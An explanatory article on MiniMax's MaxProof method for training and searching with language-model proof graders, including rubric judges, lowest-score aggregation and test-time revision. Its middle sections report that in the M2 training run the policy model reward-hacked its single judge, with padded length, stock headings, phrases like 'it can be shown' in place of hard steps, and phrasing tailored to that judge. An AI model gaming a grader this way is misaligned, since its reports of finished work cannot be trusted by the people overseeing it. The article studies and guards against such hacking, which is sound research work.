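# MaxProof: training and searching for mathematical proofs with a model as the checker

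## What is MaxProof, and what problem does it address?

MaxProof is a method for using a language model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, at the level of the hardest school competitions. During training, one model learns to write proofs, find errors in them and repair them. Given a new problem, the same model writes many proofs, checks and revises them, and submits one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented the method in *MaxProof* on 11 June. Twenty of the 23 authors list MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai, as an affiliation. The paper also has authors from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Fudan University, Peking University and Tsinghua University. MiniMax's blog post, *MaxProof*, describes the same work in plainer language and adds a few figures.

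A model that learns by trial and error needs its attempts marked, and proofs are hard to mark. A computer can instantly check whether a number is the right answer, but no program can do the same for a proof in prose. MiniMax uses other language models to mark the proofs. These models make mistakes, and much of MaxProof's design is there to handle those mistakes.

### MiniMax-M3

MaxProof trains and then uses a model called MiniMax-M3. It is a general-purpose model that MiniMax markets mainly for programming and other long tasks, and proof is one of its many skills. MiniMax released it on 1 June 2026, ten days before the paper. It takes in text, images and video, and can handle up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once. MiniMax gives its size as about 428 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which about 23 billion are used to process any one token. Only some are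 used because the model is a "mixture of experts". According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, most layers hold 128 parallel blocks, and each token passes through only four of them plus one block that all tokens share. These blocks are unrelated to the three "experts" in MaxProof's training, which are complete models.

M3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. At launch MiniMax promised to release the weights within ten days. It had not yet done so on 8 June, when Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026), an independent test, put M3 one point ahead of its closest open-weight rivals on a general index. The weights are now on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under a licence more restrictive than the usual open-source ones. Non-commercial use is free. A company that builds a product on M3 must display the words "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax, or obtain written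 permission if such products bring in more than $20 million a year.

Code for MaxProof itself is harder to find. In July 2026 the front page of MiniMax's GitHub account showed repositories for M3 and its attention mechanism, but none for MaxProof. Anyone rebuilding the search can use the paper's step-by-step algorithm, settings and outlines of three prompts, but Chen and colleagues left out the worked examples and formatting rules that the real prompts contain. MiniMax has since released the weights of a later model, M3.1 Flash, on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026), but the MaxProof results concern only M3.

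### The contests

MiniMax tested the method on problems from two contests. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the yearly world championship for secondary-school students, and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is the top round of the American national competition. Each contest has six problems worth up to 7 points each, for a maximum score of 42. A complete proof earns all 7 points, a solution with the right idea but a gap in its reasoning earns partial credit, and a lucky guess with no argument earns little or nothing.

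In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each reached gold-medal level on that year's IMO problems, scoring 35 out of 42 with proofs in ordinary language, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Google's result had official certification, while former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs. M3's score on the same six problems came almost a year later. MiniMax had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade each of M3's proofs against rubrics by human experts, and kept the lower grade. M3 set no record on these problems, and the paper is of interest mostly for its account of how MiniMax reached the score, including a training run that went wrong.

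### Answers and proofs

If a problem asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, a one-line program can compare a model's reply with the correct answer, 10,000. Comparing final answers doesn't work if the problem asks for a proof that, for every positive whole number *n*, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². One student might argue by induction: the claim holds for *n* = 1, and if the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². Another might write that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², and that the pattern clearly continues. Both finish with the same true statement, so a program that compares only the last lines would accept both, even though the second student hasn't proved it.

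The pattern-spotter would also have got 10,000 right, and models can get correct answers the same way. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA and two other institutions, attributes language models' success on final-answer problems largely to how easily a computer can reward a correct answer. It adds that the underlying reasoning is often flawed.

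A proof written in prose leaves out steps that a competent reader is expected to fill in, and it may take an approach that the people who set the problem never considered. A marker needs some understanding of the mathematics to judge whether a step introduced with "clearly" is trivial or contains the whole difficulty of the problem. Code is easier to mark, as Chen and colleagues point out, because a marker can run it against tests, which is not possible with a prose proof.

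Lean, a language for writing proofs as computer code, would change this because its checker tests every step mechanically and rejects a proof with a gap. However, both the problem and the proof must first be translated into Lean. The system in *Goedel-Architect* (2026) solved three of the six USAMO 2026 problems, but the researchers had to write the formal problem statements themselves. A translation can also miss part of the original argument, so after Lean accepts a proof, the system in *Magenta* (2026) checks whether the formal version covers the whole informal solution.

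### Learning from a fallible marker

MaxProof keeps its proofs in prose and uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes them. This model, called the policy, attempts a proof, and a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely.

In MaxProof, the policy writes several proofs for the same problem, and training compares each proof's score with the group's average. If four proofs receive 6, 2, 2 and 2 points, the average is 3, so training pushes the policy towards the proof with 6 points and away from the others. In a group with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2, the proof with 2 points would be above average, so training would favour it. If all four scores were equal, the policy would learn nothing from them. The approach is attractive because the policy never has to be shown a correct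 proof, but the quality of the scores limits how good it can become.

Those scores come from generative verifiers, which are language models that read a proof, write an assessment of it and give a score or a verdict. A verifier often works from a rubric, a problem-specific marking scheme derived from a reference solution. A rubric for the odd-number problem might give 1 point for the case *n* = 1, 5 points for the step from *n* to *n* + 1, and 1 point for combining the two. Chen and colleagues showed a strong language model a few examples written by human annotators, then had it draft the rubrics for their training problems.

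A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a flawed proof or scores it highly, for instance by giving 7 points to "the pattern clearly continues". It produces a false negative when it rejects a correct proof or scores it low. For example, a student might cut an *n* by *n* square of dots into nested L-shaped strips and explain why the strips contain 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 2*n* − 1 dots. This proof is correct, but a verifier that applies the rubric too rigidly will look for an induction step, find none, and take off most of the marks.

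In training, false positives do more harm than false negatives. A false negative usually wastes one good attempt out of many, but a false positive trains the policy to imitate a bad proof, so the next batch will contain more like it. MiniMax therefore accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives, both in training and in the later search.

Enough false positives of the same kind lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the grader's weaknesses instead of getting better at the task. This takes no intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. If proofs sometimes earn full marks with "it can be shown that" in place of the hard step, training makes the phrase more common. MiniMax had already run into this problem in its M2 cycle, the previous round of model development, when proof training with a single judge (one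 model that scores the proofs) ended in reward hacking.

### Many attempts, one submission

Test-time scaling uses more computation on each answer, for example by having the model try a problem many times. Unlike training, it doesn't change the model's parameters. How much it can help depends on the gap between best@K and pass@1. Best@K is the score of the best of *K* attempts, chosen with perfect knowledge of which is best. Pass@1 is the score of the single answer a system submits.

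Suppose a model writes four proofs for one problem, and they deserve 0, 2, 7 and 2 points. Its best@4 is 7, while a single attempt without search would score 2.75 points on average. A system that writes all four and then chooses one gets a pass@1 of 7 if its checker ranks the complete, 7-point proof highest, and a pass@1 of 2 if it ranks one of the 2-point proofs highest.

The gap can become very large with more attempts. If a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 32 succeeds is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. With a perfect marker to pick out the correct proof, a model that usually fails would almost always succeed. In practice, attempts by the same model are far from independent, and all 32 can fail if it lacks the key idea. The system also has no perfect marker during an exam, so it has to rely on its own verifier,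 and a single false positive can put a flawed proof ahead of a sound one.

MiniMax says the open-source community had already worked out the recipe of raising best@K through training, then using test-time scaling to convert it into a more stable pass@1. MaxProof's search not only chooses among attempts but also revises the promising ones, so the final collection can contain a better proof than any in the first batch.

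### From a training problem to a submitted proof

The method starts with an olympiad problem from a public source and a human-written solution. A language model turns the solution into a rubric, and the model being trained writes a group of proofs. The training verifier, a four-layer system that relies on outside models, then scores each proof. Fixed rules give zero to empty, repetitive or overlong texts, a model strips out stock headings and phrases, three judges grade what is left, and the lowest grade becomes the reward. Many rounds of this produce the Proof Expert, which specializes in writing proofs. MiniMax uses the flawed proofs and critiques from this process to train a Verifier Expert, which finds errors, and a Fixer Expert, which repairs them, and merges all three experts into M3. To solve a contest problem that MiniMax kept out of the proof-training data, M3 writes 32 proofs, checks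 each one four times, and counts only the lowest score. Then, for up to ten rounds, it picks four of the best proofs without full marks and revises each in two ways, once by fixing the listed errors and once by trying a different approach, and it checks the new versions the same way. The search stops early if two proofs reach full marks. In a final tournament, M3 compares the top candidates in pairs, and the system submits the winner. Chen and colleagues report that M3 scored 35 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 out of 42 on USAMO 2026 with this procedure.

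## What went wrong when one model graded the training proofs?

In MiniMax's M2 cycle, a single judge model graded each proof against a rubric. The rising scores at first looked like success, but on closer inspection MiniMax's researchers concluded that the policy had learned to write in a way that earned high scores from the judge, while its mathematics had hardly improved.

Testing the policy on new problems did not expose this. Chen and colleagues describe a private evaluation set on which the score also rose, but the judge used in training graded that set too. If a judge never detects missing steps, a policy that leaves steps out will score well even on new problems.

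### Four learned tricks

Chen and colleagues identify four habits the policy learned. One was writing longer proofs, which are more likely to contain the words a rubric requires and make it harder for a judge to spot a missing argument. Another was using a fixed format, with "Step 1" headings, a "Verification" section and a "Final Answer" block, even on problems where this layout made no mathematical sense.

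It also replaced hard steps with phrases such as "it can be shown" or "after simplification". In the odd-number example, such a proof would contain a check of *n* = 1, a statement that the proof is by induction, and a claim that the *n* + 1 case follows after simplification. It would have everything in the rubric except the one line of algebra worth 5 of the 7 points.

The last habit was tailoring proofs to this particular judge, by using phrasings it rewarded and making the kinds of error it tended not to penalize. Chen and colleagues consider this the most harmful of the four, because the score can rise a long way while the proofs get no better or even get worse. It is also the vaguest, and it overlaps with the others, since writing long proofs with tidy headings for a judge that rewards them is also a way of tailoring proofs to that judge.

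Training favours any proof that scores above its group's average, so even small quirks of the judge can shape what the model writes. If several proofs are equally weak but the judge scores the one with a "Verification" section slightly higher, such sections become more common. Once every proof has one, it no longer lifts any proof above the average, and the judge's next quirk determines which proof does score above it.

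*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* provides separate evidence that model judges have weaknesses of this kind. Reinforcement learning improved the judges' proof-grading metrics but not their precision on final-answer problems. The researchers inferred that current models often reward style or correct-looking procedure over valid mathematics. They did not follow a policy as it trained against a judge for hundreds of steps, but the M2 run is an example of what can happen in that case.

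### What changed as the scores rose

The visible part of a typical proof grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, and the policy's hidden reasoning also got longer. During training, the share of proofs opening with "To prove" or "To solve" fell from about 80% to 10%, while the share opening with "We are given" rose from about 10% to 90%. The stock headings and sections spread to between 70% and 80% of proofs.

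None of this shows that the proofs got worse. Filling in gaps makes a proof longer, and "We are given" is a harmless way to begin. Chen and colleagues call the drifts independent, but that is too strong. Extra headings and a verification section add length, and the opening is part of the same template. To tell whether the policy was being rewarded for flawed proofs, MiniMax needed a measure of correctness from outside the training loop.

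For this it used another scorer, which it calls an oracle. Chen and colleagues' blog post counts a proof as a false positive if the training judge scored it at least 0.7 and the oracle scored it at most 0.3. The share of false positives rose from about 2.9% to 8.0% during training.

The results of the paper's second check look much worse. Chen and colleagues took 30 proofs with full marks from training steps 200 to 250 and gave them to a second model, along with the same problem, reference solution and rubric. It graded 17% of them as correct (5 proofs), 50% as partly correct (15) and 33% as incorrect (10). Its scores averaged 0.55, against 0.99 from the training judge.

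The 8% and the 33% can both be right because they are shares of different things. The 8% is a share of all the proofs the policy wrote, while the 33% is a share of only those with full marks from the training judge. As a made-up example, if the policy writes 1,000 proofs and the judge scores 240 highly, of which 80 are bad, then false positives make up 8% of all the proofs and 33% of the highly scored ones. Training pushes the policy towards its highly scored proofs, so the 33% is the better measure of what it was learning from. The cut-offs also differ. A proof with 1.0 from the training judge and 0.5 from the oracle doesn't count towards the 8%, and half of the 30 proofs were only partly correct.

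The rise from 2.9% to 8.0% also has more than one possible explanation. A highly scored proof may have been more likely to be bad late in training than early on. Or the judge may have scored more proofs highly while the share of those that were bad stayed the same. For example, if it had scored 10% of proofs highly at the start and 28% at the end, and 29% of those were bad in both periods, the rate would have risen by almost exactly as much. Training was rewarding more bad proofs in either case, but the judge had become easier to fool only in the first.

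The 30 proofs are a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, the true share of incorrect ones could plausibly be anywhere between a fifth and a half. They also come from one stretch of training, so they cannot show a change over time. Selecting proofs that one judge gave full marks tends to favor those the judge overrated most, so any other judge would give them a lower average, even in a run with no reward hacking. A matching batch from the first few steps would have shown how much of the gap between 0.99 and 0.55 came from training.

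### The dashboard

MiniMax afterwards put together a dashboard of nine signals to catch this kind of drift while a run is still going. Four of them concern scores:

- the gap between scores on training problems and on evaluation problems
- an abnormal split of the scores into two clusters
- the difference in score between proof problems and other problems
- an overall "hack score"

The other five concern the text:

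- the length of the visible proof and of the hidden reasoning
- the spread of stock headings and sections
- the spread of stock openings
- how often the policy interrupts its hidden reasoning with "Wait" to correct itself
- how often it uses hand-waving phrases

The idea is that researchers should read a rising score alongside everything else that is changing, because the score means little by itself. Reward hacking in the M2 run was a slow shift in how the policy wrote, with no single moment when the run broke, so a test at the end would have been a poor way to find it.

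None of the nine signals checks a proof's mathematics, and some would be easy to get around. For example, counting phrases like "it can be shown" misses a policy that skips a step without using such a phrase. MiniMax also chose the signals after it knew what had gone wrong, so their good fit to the M2 run doesn't tell us how early they would catch a different failure. Chen and colleagues also describe one of the four published graphs inconsistently. They call it the score on the private evaluation set in the main text, but the false-positive rate in the caption. Both quantities rose in this run, though only a higher score would normally be a good sign.

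### Coins in six boxes

The paper's appendix contains excerpts from four proofs, one for each habit, that received full marks in training. The second judge scored them between 0.05 and 0.1. Three of the problems have published solutions, so readers can check the second judge as well as the policy.

Chen and colleagues illustrate excess length with Problem 5 of IMO 2010, an odd choice because the visible proof has 5,255 characters, about half of what the policy's proofs eventually reached. The problem starts with six boxes in a row, each holding one coin. A player can take a coin from any of the first five boxes and put two coins in the next box, or take a coin from any of the first four boxes and swap the contents of the next two. The task is to determine whether these moves can leave the first five boxes empty and exactly 2010 to the power 2010²⁰¹⁰ coins in the last.

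The policy answered yes. It gave each coin a weight of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1, depending on its box, with the heaviest on the left. The doubling move leaves the total weight unchanged, since a coin of weight 32, for example, becomes two of weight 16. A swap can change the total, and the policy's formula for the change is correct. The policy then showed how a swap could take the total from 63 to 64 and asserted that the player can reach any larger total in the same way. It tried a few divisibility tests, found no obstacle and declared the target reachable.

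That proof is bad because failing to find an obstacle doesn't show that something is possible, and getting from 63 to 64 is far from reaching an astronomically large number. Every swap uses up a coin, and Zantema (2011) points out in *A problem from IMO 2010* that the game always ends. The difficulty is making the number grow enormously before the coins on the left run out.

The second judge identified the gap and gave the proof 0.05, but it also concluded that the correct answer is no. It assigned the weights in the opposite order, from 1 on the left to 32 on the right, and used 2⁵ ≡ −1 (mod 2011) to conclude that neither move changes the remainder when the total is divided by 2011. That congruence is false because 2⁵ + 1 is 33, which is not divisible by 2011. The conclusion about the moves is also false, because exchanging the coin in the first box for two in the second raises the total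 from 63 to 66.

Zantema, who proposed the problem for the olympiad, answers yes and gives a full construction. A few moves collect seven coins in the third box and empty the others. Moving all the coins from one box to the next doubles their number, and a swap then brings them back but uses up one coin from further left. Repeating this produces powers of two, and repeating the longer procedure produces towers of powers, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power 2. The seven coins yield a tower of seven 2s in the fourth box, which is more than enough because the target is smaller than a tower of six. The player then removes the surplus one coin at a time, by swapping the two empty boxes on the right, until the fourth box holds exactly a quarter of the target. Moving these coins through the last two boxes doubles them twice and reaches the target.

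So the policy's answer was right, and the second judge's "decisive" objection was false. The judge also objected, fairly, that the policy had not shown how to reach the position it used to get to 64, with 1, 18 and 23 coins in the last three boxes. That position can be reached with 36 doubling moves (1, 3, 7, 14 and 11 from the first five boxes in turn). Chen and colleagues repeat the wrong answer in their own discussion. They also suggest that the policy's hidden reasoning, almost 114,000 characters, went into surface form instead of a search for an invariant, but no invariant could have ruled out a position that the player can reach.

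### A tile without its picture

The example of format hacking comes from a Chinese problem collection. The task is to decide whether copies of a tile made of four unit squares can be laid on a rectangular floor so that every unit square of the floor lies under the same number of tiles. The floor measures 2004 by 2006 in one case and 2005 by 2006 in the other. The tile's shape appears only in a figure, and the policy had only the text. It assumed the tile was a 2 × 2 square, wrote several neatly numbered steps about that square, and answered yes for the first floor and no for the second.

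The second judge objected that the policy had no grounds for choosing this shape and had barely argued against the others. Both objections are correct, and one of the policy's reasons for choosing the square is false. It ruled out a straight tile (four squares in a line) because it claimed that such tiles could cover any floor evenly, while the question seemed to call for two different answers.

A colouring shows the mistake. If the floor's diagonals are painted in four repeating colours, a straight tile always covers one square of each colour, so an even covering requires equally many squares of every colour. On the 2005 by 2006 floor, 2,004 of the rows together contain the colours equally often. The last row has 2,006 squares, which is not a multiple of four, so two colours appear once more than the others and an even covering is impossible. On the other floor, an even covering is easy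 because 501 straight tiles fill a line of 2,004 squares. The answer for the straight tile is therefore yes on one floor and no on the other, as it is for the square tile, so the policy couldn't tell the two tiles apart by guessing which answer was expected.

In this case, the training data was at fault as well as the judge. Without the figure, no policy could have known which tile to write about, so rewarding a policy for picking one teaches it to guess.

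### Unlucky numbers

To illustrate skipped steps, Chen and colleagues use a problem from the 2010 All-Russian Olympiad. A positive whole number *n* is "unlucky" if it cannot be written as (*x*² − 1)/(*y*² − 1) with whole numbers *x* and *y* greater than 1. The appendix gives the task as finding all unlucky numbers, but the original problem is easier. The official booklet, *Материалы для проведения заключительного этапа XXXVI Всероссийской математической олимпиады школьников* (Агаханов, Белов-Канель and colleagues, 2010), asks only whether there are finitely or infinitely many. Ovchinnikov (2019) gives the same question in English in *All-Russian Olympiad 2010*. The official answer is "infinitely many", which is also what the policy put in its answer box.

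One infinite family of unlucky numbers is enough to prove that answer, and the official solution uses the squares of odd primes. Suppose *p* is an odd prime and *p*²(*y*² − 1) = *x*² − 1. Then *p*² divides (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). The two factors differ by 2, so *p* can divide only one of them, and *p*² must divide that one. Hence *x* = *kp*² − 1 or *x* = *kp*² + 1 for some positive whole number *k*. In the first case, *y*² equals *k*²*p*² − 2*k* + 1, which lies strictly between (*kp* − 1)² and (*kp*)². No square lies between two consecutive squares, so this is impossible, and the other case fails in the same way.

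The policy tried to prove a stronger claim, that the square of every odd number *m* ≥ 3 is unlucky. It wrote that *x* must be one more or one less than a multiple of *m*, and that "plugging into the equation and simplifying" leads to contradictions, but it didn't derive any. The claim is also false, because (26² − 1)/(2² − 1) = 675/3 = 225 = 15². Here *x* is 26, which is neither one more nor one less than a multiple of 15. The step about *x* is valid when *m* is prime, so restricting *m* to primes and adding a few lines of algebra would have given the official proof.

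The second judge noticed that the contradiction was missing, but it tried to refute the claim with a false equation, 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1). The right-hand side is 24/3, or 8, and 9 is in fact unlucky because it is the square of an odd prime. Chen and colleagues rely on this error when they write that a judge could reject the answer at once by checking whether the boxed set contains 9. The box contained only the words "infinitely many", not a set.

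The judge also complained that the policy only named a technique for showing that every unlucky number is a square, without carrying it out. This is true, but the technique works and takes one line. For every non-square *n* there are positive whole numbers *u* and *v* with *u*² − *nv*² = 1, and then *x* = *u* + *nv* and *y* = *u* + *v* have the required property. The original question doesn't require this step.

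### A game on a grid

The last example, which illustrates judge-specific preference, is Problem 4 of the 2019 Balkan Mathematical Olympiad. Anna starts with a token in the middle of a square grid, 2,019 steps from each edge. Bob plays first, and on each turn he deletes at most two points on each edge. Anna then moves exactly three steps. She wins if she reaches an edge point that Bob has not deleted. Does she have a winning strategy?

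She does not have a winning strategy, as a worked solution by Rowland (2019) in *Balkan Mathematical Olympiad 2019* shows. The policy's boxed answer was "No". The summary by Chen and colleagues swaps the roles and asks whether the player who blocks has a winning strategy, for which the answer would be yes.

The policy's proof relied on the fact that after *k* turns Bob can have deleted 2*k* points on an edge, which is over 1,300 by the time Anna gets close, while she never has more than seven within reach. This count is not enough, because Bob has to have deleted the right points and Anna can change direction late. The proof also included the false claim that Bob clears all the edge points while the token is still far away. He needs 2,019 turns for that, and Anna can reach the edge after 673.

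Rowland's solution has Bob begin by deleting every third point. Any three neighbouring points then include one that is already gone, so when Anna is two steps from the edge, Bob needs only two deletions to clear the three points in front of her. The solution also covers the cases where Anna stands right next to the edge, threatening five points, and where she runs straight at it before Bob has finished. Bob has just enough time, and Rowland notes that Anna wins on grids where the distance to the edge is not a multiple of three. The policy's count would apply equally to a distance of 2,020, so it would "prove" that Bob can stop Anna on a grid where he can't.

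Here the second judge found the main flaw, which is that the policy had treated Bob's deletions as if they didn't depend on Anna's path. It made no false claims of its own.

### How far to trust the second judge

All four proofs have serious gaps, and an olympiad marker would give them few points or none. In that sense the low scores are correct, as is MiniMax's main finding that its single judge gave full marks to proofs that didn't deserve them.

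The second judge is unreliable, though. In two of its four published verdicts, the refutation it presented as decisive was false, and a few seconds of arithmetic would have shown it. The judge had reference solutions, so on the coin problem either the reference was wrong or the judge contradicted it. Both errors made the policy's work look worse than it was. If this is typical, fewer than 33% of the 30 proofs were incorrect. But such a judge can also miss flaws, and four hand-picked cases can't show which kind of error is more common. The 17%, 50% and 33% are best read as a measure of how much two models disagreed.

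The oracle used to calculate the 2.9% and 8.0% figures may have similar faults. If it was too strict by the same amount throughout, both figures are too high but the rise is real. If it became stricter as the policy's style changed, the oracle caused part of the rise.

Chen and colleagues attribute the judge's inflated scores to polish and confident wording. The published solutions also suggest an explanation they don't discuss. In the three cases with a published solution, the policy's final answer was correct. The training judge had a reference solution too, and it may have scored the proofs too high because the final answers matched. One could test this by giving the judge the same weak arguments in plain language, and then again with a wrong final answer. If the matching answer was the cause, removing stock phrases before grading would not help much.

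For M3, MiniMax removed them, replaced the single judge with several, and kept the lowest score. Under that rule, even a complete solution to the coin problem can fail if one judge wrongly rejects it.

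## How is the proof writer trained on grades from other models?

The training verifier, which gives each of the Proof Expert's proofs a written assessment and a score, stays the same throughout the run, so any loophole it has at the start remains until the end. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a different approach, which MiniMax used for a model from the year before M3. The reward model there favoured long answers regardless of their quality, and correcting it in advance often failed to prevent trouble during training. The researchers therefore tracked answer lengths during the run and recalibrated the reward model when answers grew longer without getting better. For M3's proofs, MiniMax tried to close the loopholes beforehand.

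Frontier models from outside the M series grade the proofs. Chen and colleagues do not name these models. A company can also train its own judge, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which alternates between improving the verifier and the proof writer. MiniMax decided against this because its own models were not yet good enough at checking proofs to supply a reliable reward. Grading one proof with the outside models takes from seconds to tens of seconds, which noticeably slows training.

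### Four layers between a proof and its reward

Before any judge reads a proof, fixed rules give a zero to any that is empty, never closes its hidden reasoning, repeats boilerplate in a loop, or exceeds a length limit. Those proofs skip the other layers. The rules are aimed at the long, templated proofs of the M2 run, but they can only catch extreme cases. For example, a length limit low enough to block the coin proof from that run would also block many complete olympiad solutions.

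In the second layer, a strong outside model rewrites the proof in a neutral format. It removes stock openings, "Step 1" headings and "Verification" sections, so that two proofs with the same mathematics look much the same to the judges. The policy then gains nothing from writing tidy headings, even if a judge grades them more favourably. This is the main defence against the fixed template and against phrasings that a particular judge rewards.

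Rewriting a proof before grading can hide a gap or create one. A strong model asked to tidy a proof may fill in missing steps, for instance by replacing "after simplification" with the missing line of algebra, and the policy would then get marks for a step it never wrote. The model could also delete a "Verification" section that the proof needs. For example, if a problem asks for all functions with some property, a full solution must check that the functions it found have the property. Chen and colleagues do not report how often either problem occurs.

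Three judges then score the rewritten proof in parallel. Two have the rubric, which keeps their marks for partial progress consistent. The third has no rubric and must look for errors directly. A judge following the rubric might give full marks to an odd-number proof whose *n* + 1 case "follows after simplification", but a judge that only checks whether each step follows from the last should notice the gap. This layer is mainly meant to catch skipped steps, and using more than one model also makes it harder for the policy to specialize in getting high marks from one judge.

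Chen and colleagues explain in their blog post that MiniMax used two models and two modes (with and without a rubric), so at least two of the three judges must be the same model with different instructions.

The fourth layer takes the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Scores of 7, 7 and 3 give a reward of 3, whereas their average is 5.7 and their median is 7. Other groups grade proofs similarly. For example, the verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check.

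The layers match the M2 habits only loosely. Chen and colleagues write in the main text that the fixed rules target format and judge-specific tricks, but in an appendix that they target length and format. More importantly, they report no training run with a layer removed, so we can't tell which layers mattered. M3 also started from a different base model than the M2 run. An easy partial test would have been to run the 30 full-mark proofs from the M2 run through the new verifier, adding one layer at a time, to see when the bad ones lost their marks.

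### The arithmetic of the lowest score

Suppose each judge accepts 10% of bad proofs and rejects 10% of good ones, and the judges err independently. Because a proof passes only if all three accept it, a bad proof passes with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, and a good one with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. The rule therefore rejects nearly all bad proofs, but also 27.1% of good ones.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common good proofs are. On hard problems most attempts fail, so a batch of 1,000 proofs might contain only 100 good ones. A single judge would accept 90 good proofs and 90 bad ones, so half the proofs it accepted would be wrong. If three independent judges all had to accept a proof, about 73 good proofs and one bad one would pass.

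The second figure no longer holds if the judges all miss the same kind of flaw. Suppose 5% of bad proofs contain such a flaw. Each judge's overall error rate stays at 10% if it also accepts about 5.3% of the other bad proofs, independently of the other judges. About 5% of bad proofs then pass all three judges instead of 0.1%, or about 45 of the 900 in the batch.

| Judging 100 good and 900 bad proofs | Good proofs accepted | Bad proofs accepted | Bad share of accepted proofs |
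|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Three independent judges, lowest score | 73 | 1 | 1% |
| Three judges with a shared blind spot, lowest score | 73 | 45 | 38% |

A fourth judge with the same blind spot would hardly help, and neither would a tenth, because those 45 proofs would pass every time.

### How much do judges' errors overlap?

Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, three judges with that average correlation would be worth about 1.7 independent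 votes. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous enough to divide human readers, so the overlap could be smaller for proofs.

Using one model twice probably makes the judges' errors even less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss of independence among ten judges. In that study, two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. MiniMax gives its repeated judge different instructions the second time, but the same study found that changing the style of the prompt does not remove shared errors.

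Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful evidence on proofs themselves in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They had GPT-5-mini check 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. In one condition, the model read each proof once. In another, it read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejected the proof as soon as any reading found an error. Their combined scores imply that a single reading caught about 66% of flawed proofs, and the repeated readings caught 82%. The share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 85%. Majority voting over several readings barely helped.

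So a strict rule does work on real proofs, with a modest drawback, but much less well than it would if the readings' errors were independent. In that case, three readings that each missed 34% of flawed proofs would all miss about 4%, but in fact all three missed 18%. Some of that gap is harmless, since short proofs were not fully split, and a solution that people had given 6 points out of 7 counted as flawed. Still, once the model has missed a flaw, it seems more likely to miss it again.

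Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, conclude that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends mostly on whether the policy can find the grader's blind spot. The size of the blind spot at the start of training may matter less. In one of those studies, a judge wrongly favored certain stock openings, and after training 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, researchers deliberately rewarded a useless keyword, and the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. However, the policy did not learn to exploit a planted reward that was given only half the time.

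That last result is the best argument for the lowest-score rule. A phrase that fools one judge is rewarded only if it also gets past the other two, so most quirks of a single judge should be rewarded too rarely for the writer to learn to exploit them, though a flaw that fools all three is rewarded every time. The argument is plausible but has little direct evidence, because the survey's studies of how to combine judges did not test their methods in reinforcement learning, and MiniMax used the rule there without a comparison run.

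### What do wrongly rejected proofs cost?

Chen and colleagues accept that some correct proofs will be marked wrong because they expect each false negative to waste only one attempt among many. They prefer a trustworthy reward even if it makes training slower.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how random grading errors affect training that compares right-or-wrong scores within a group. The policy improves if the share of good answers accepted minus the share of bad answers accepted is above zero, and gets worse if it is below. In the example above, this difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for one judge and 0.729 − 0.001 = 0.728 for three independent judges with the lowest-score rule. By this measure, three judges would give MiniMax a slightly weaker signal than one. The justification for using three therefore has to come from errors that the policy can learn to trigger,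 which the analysis leaves out.

Random false negatives seem to do little harm to training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. With both error rates at 5%, the policy's average test score peaked at 0.892. The peak was 0.896 when only the share of correct programs rejected was raised to 50%, and 0.878 when only the share of wrong programs accepted was raised to 50%. These are mostly single runs, and the researchers warn against concluding from them that strict graders are better in general.

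However, a strict judge's rejections are unlikely to be random. A judge that follows the rubric too closely will mark down an unusual argument like the dot-counting proof every time. Two of MiniMax's three judges have the rubric, and either can fail a proof on its own, so training will tend to favour textbook arguments. Chen and colleagues see a related effect in the finished model, M3, whose solutions to three of the easier IMO 2025 problems are correct but rely on exhaustive case analysis. They attribute this to a reward that made the most defensible argument the safest one.

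False negatives may also be most common on the hardest problems, where good proofs are scarcest. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If the policy solves a problem only once in 20 attempts, rejecting that proof discards the only correct one.

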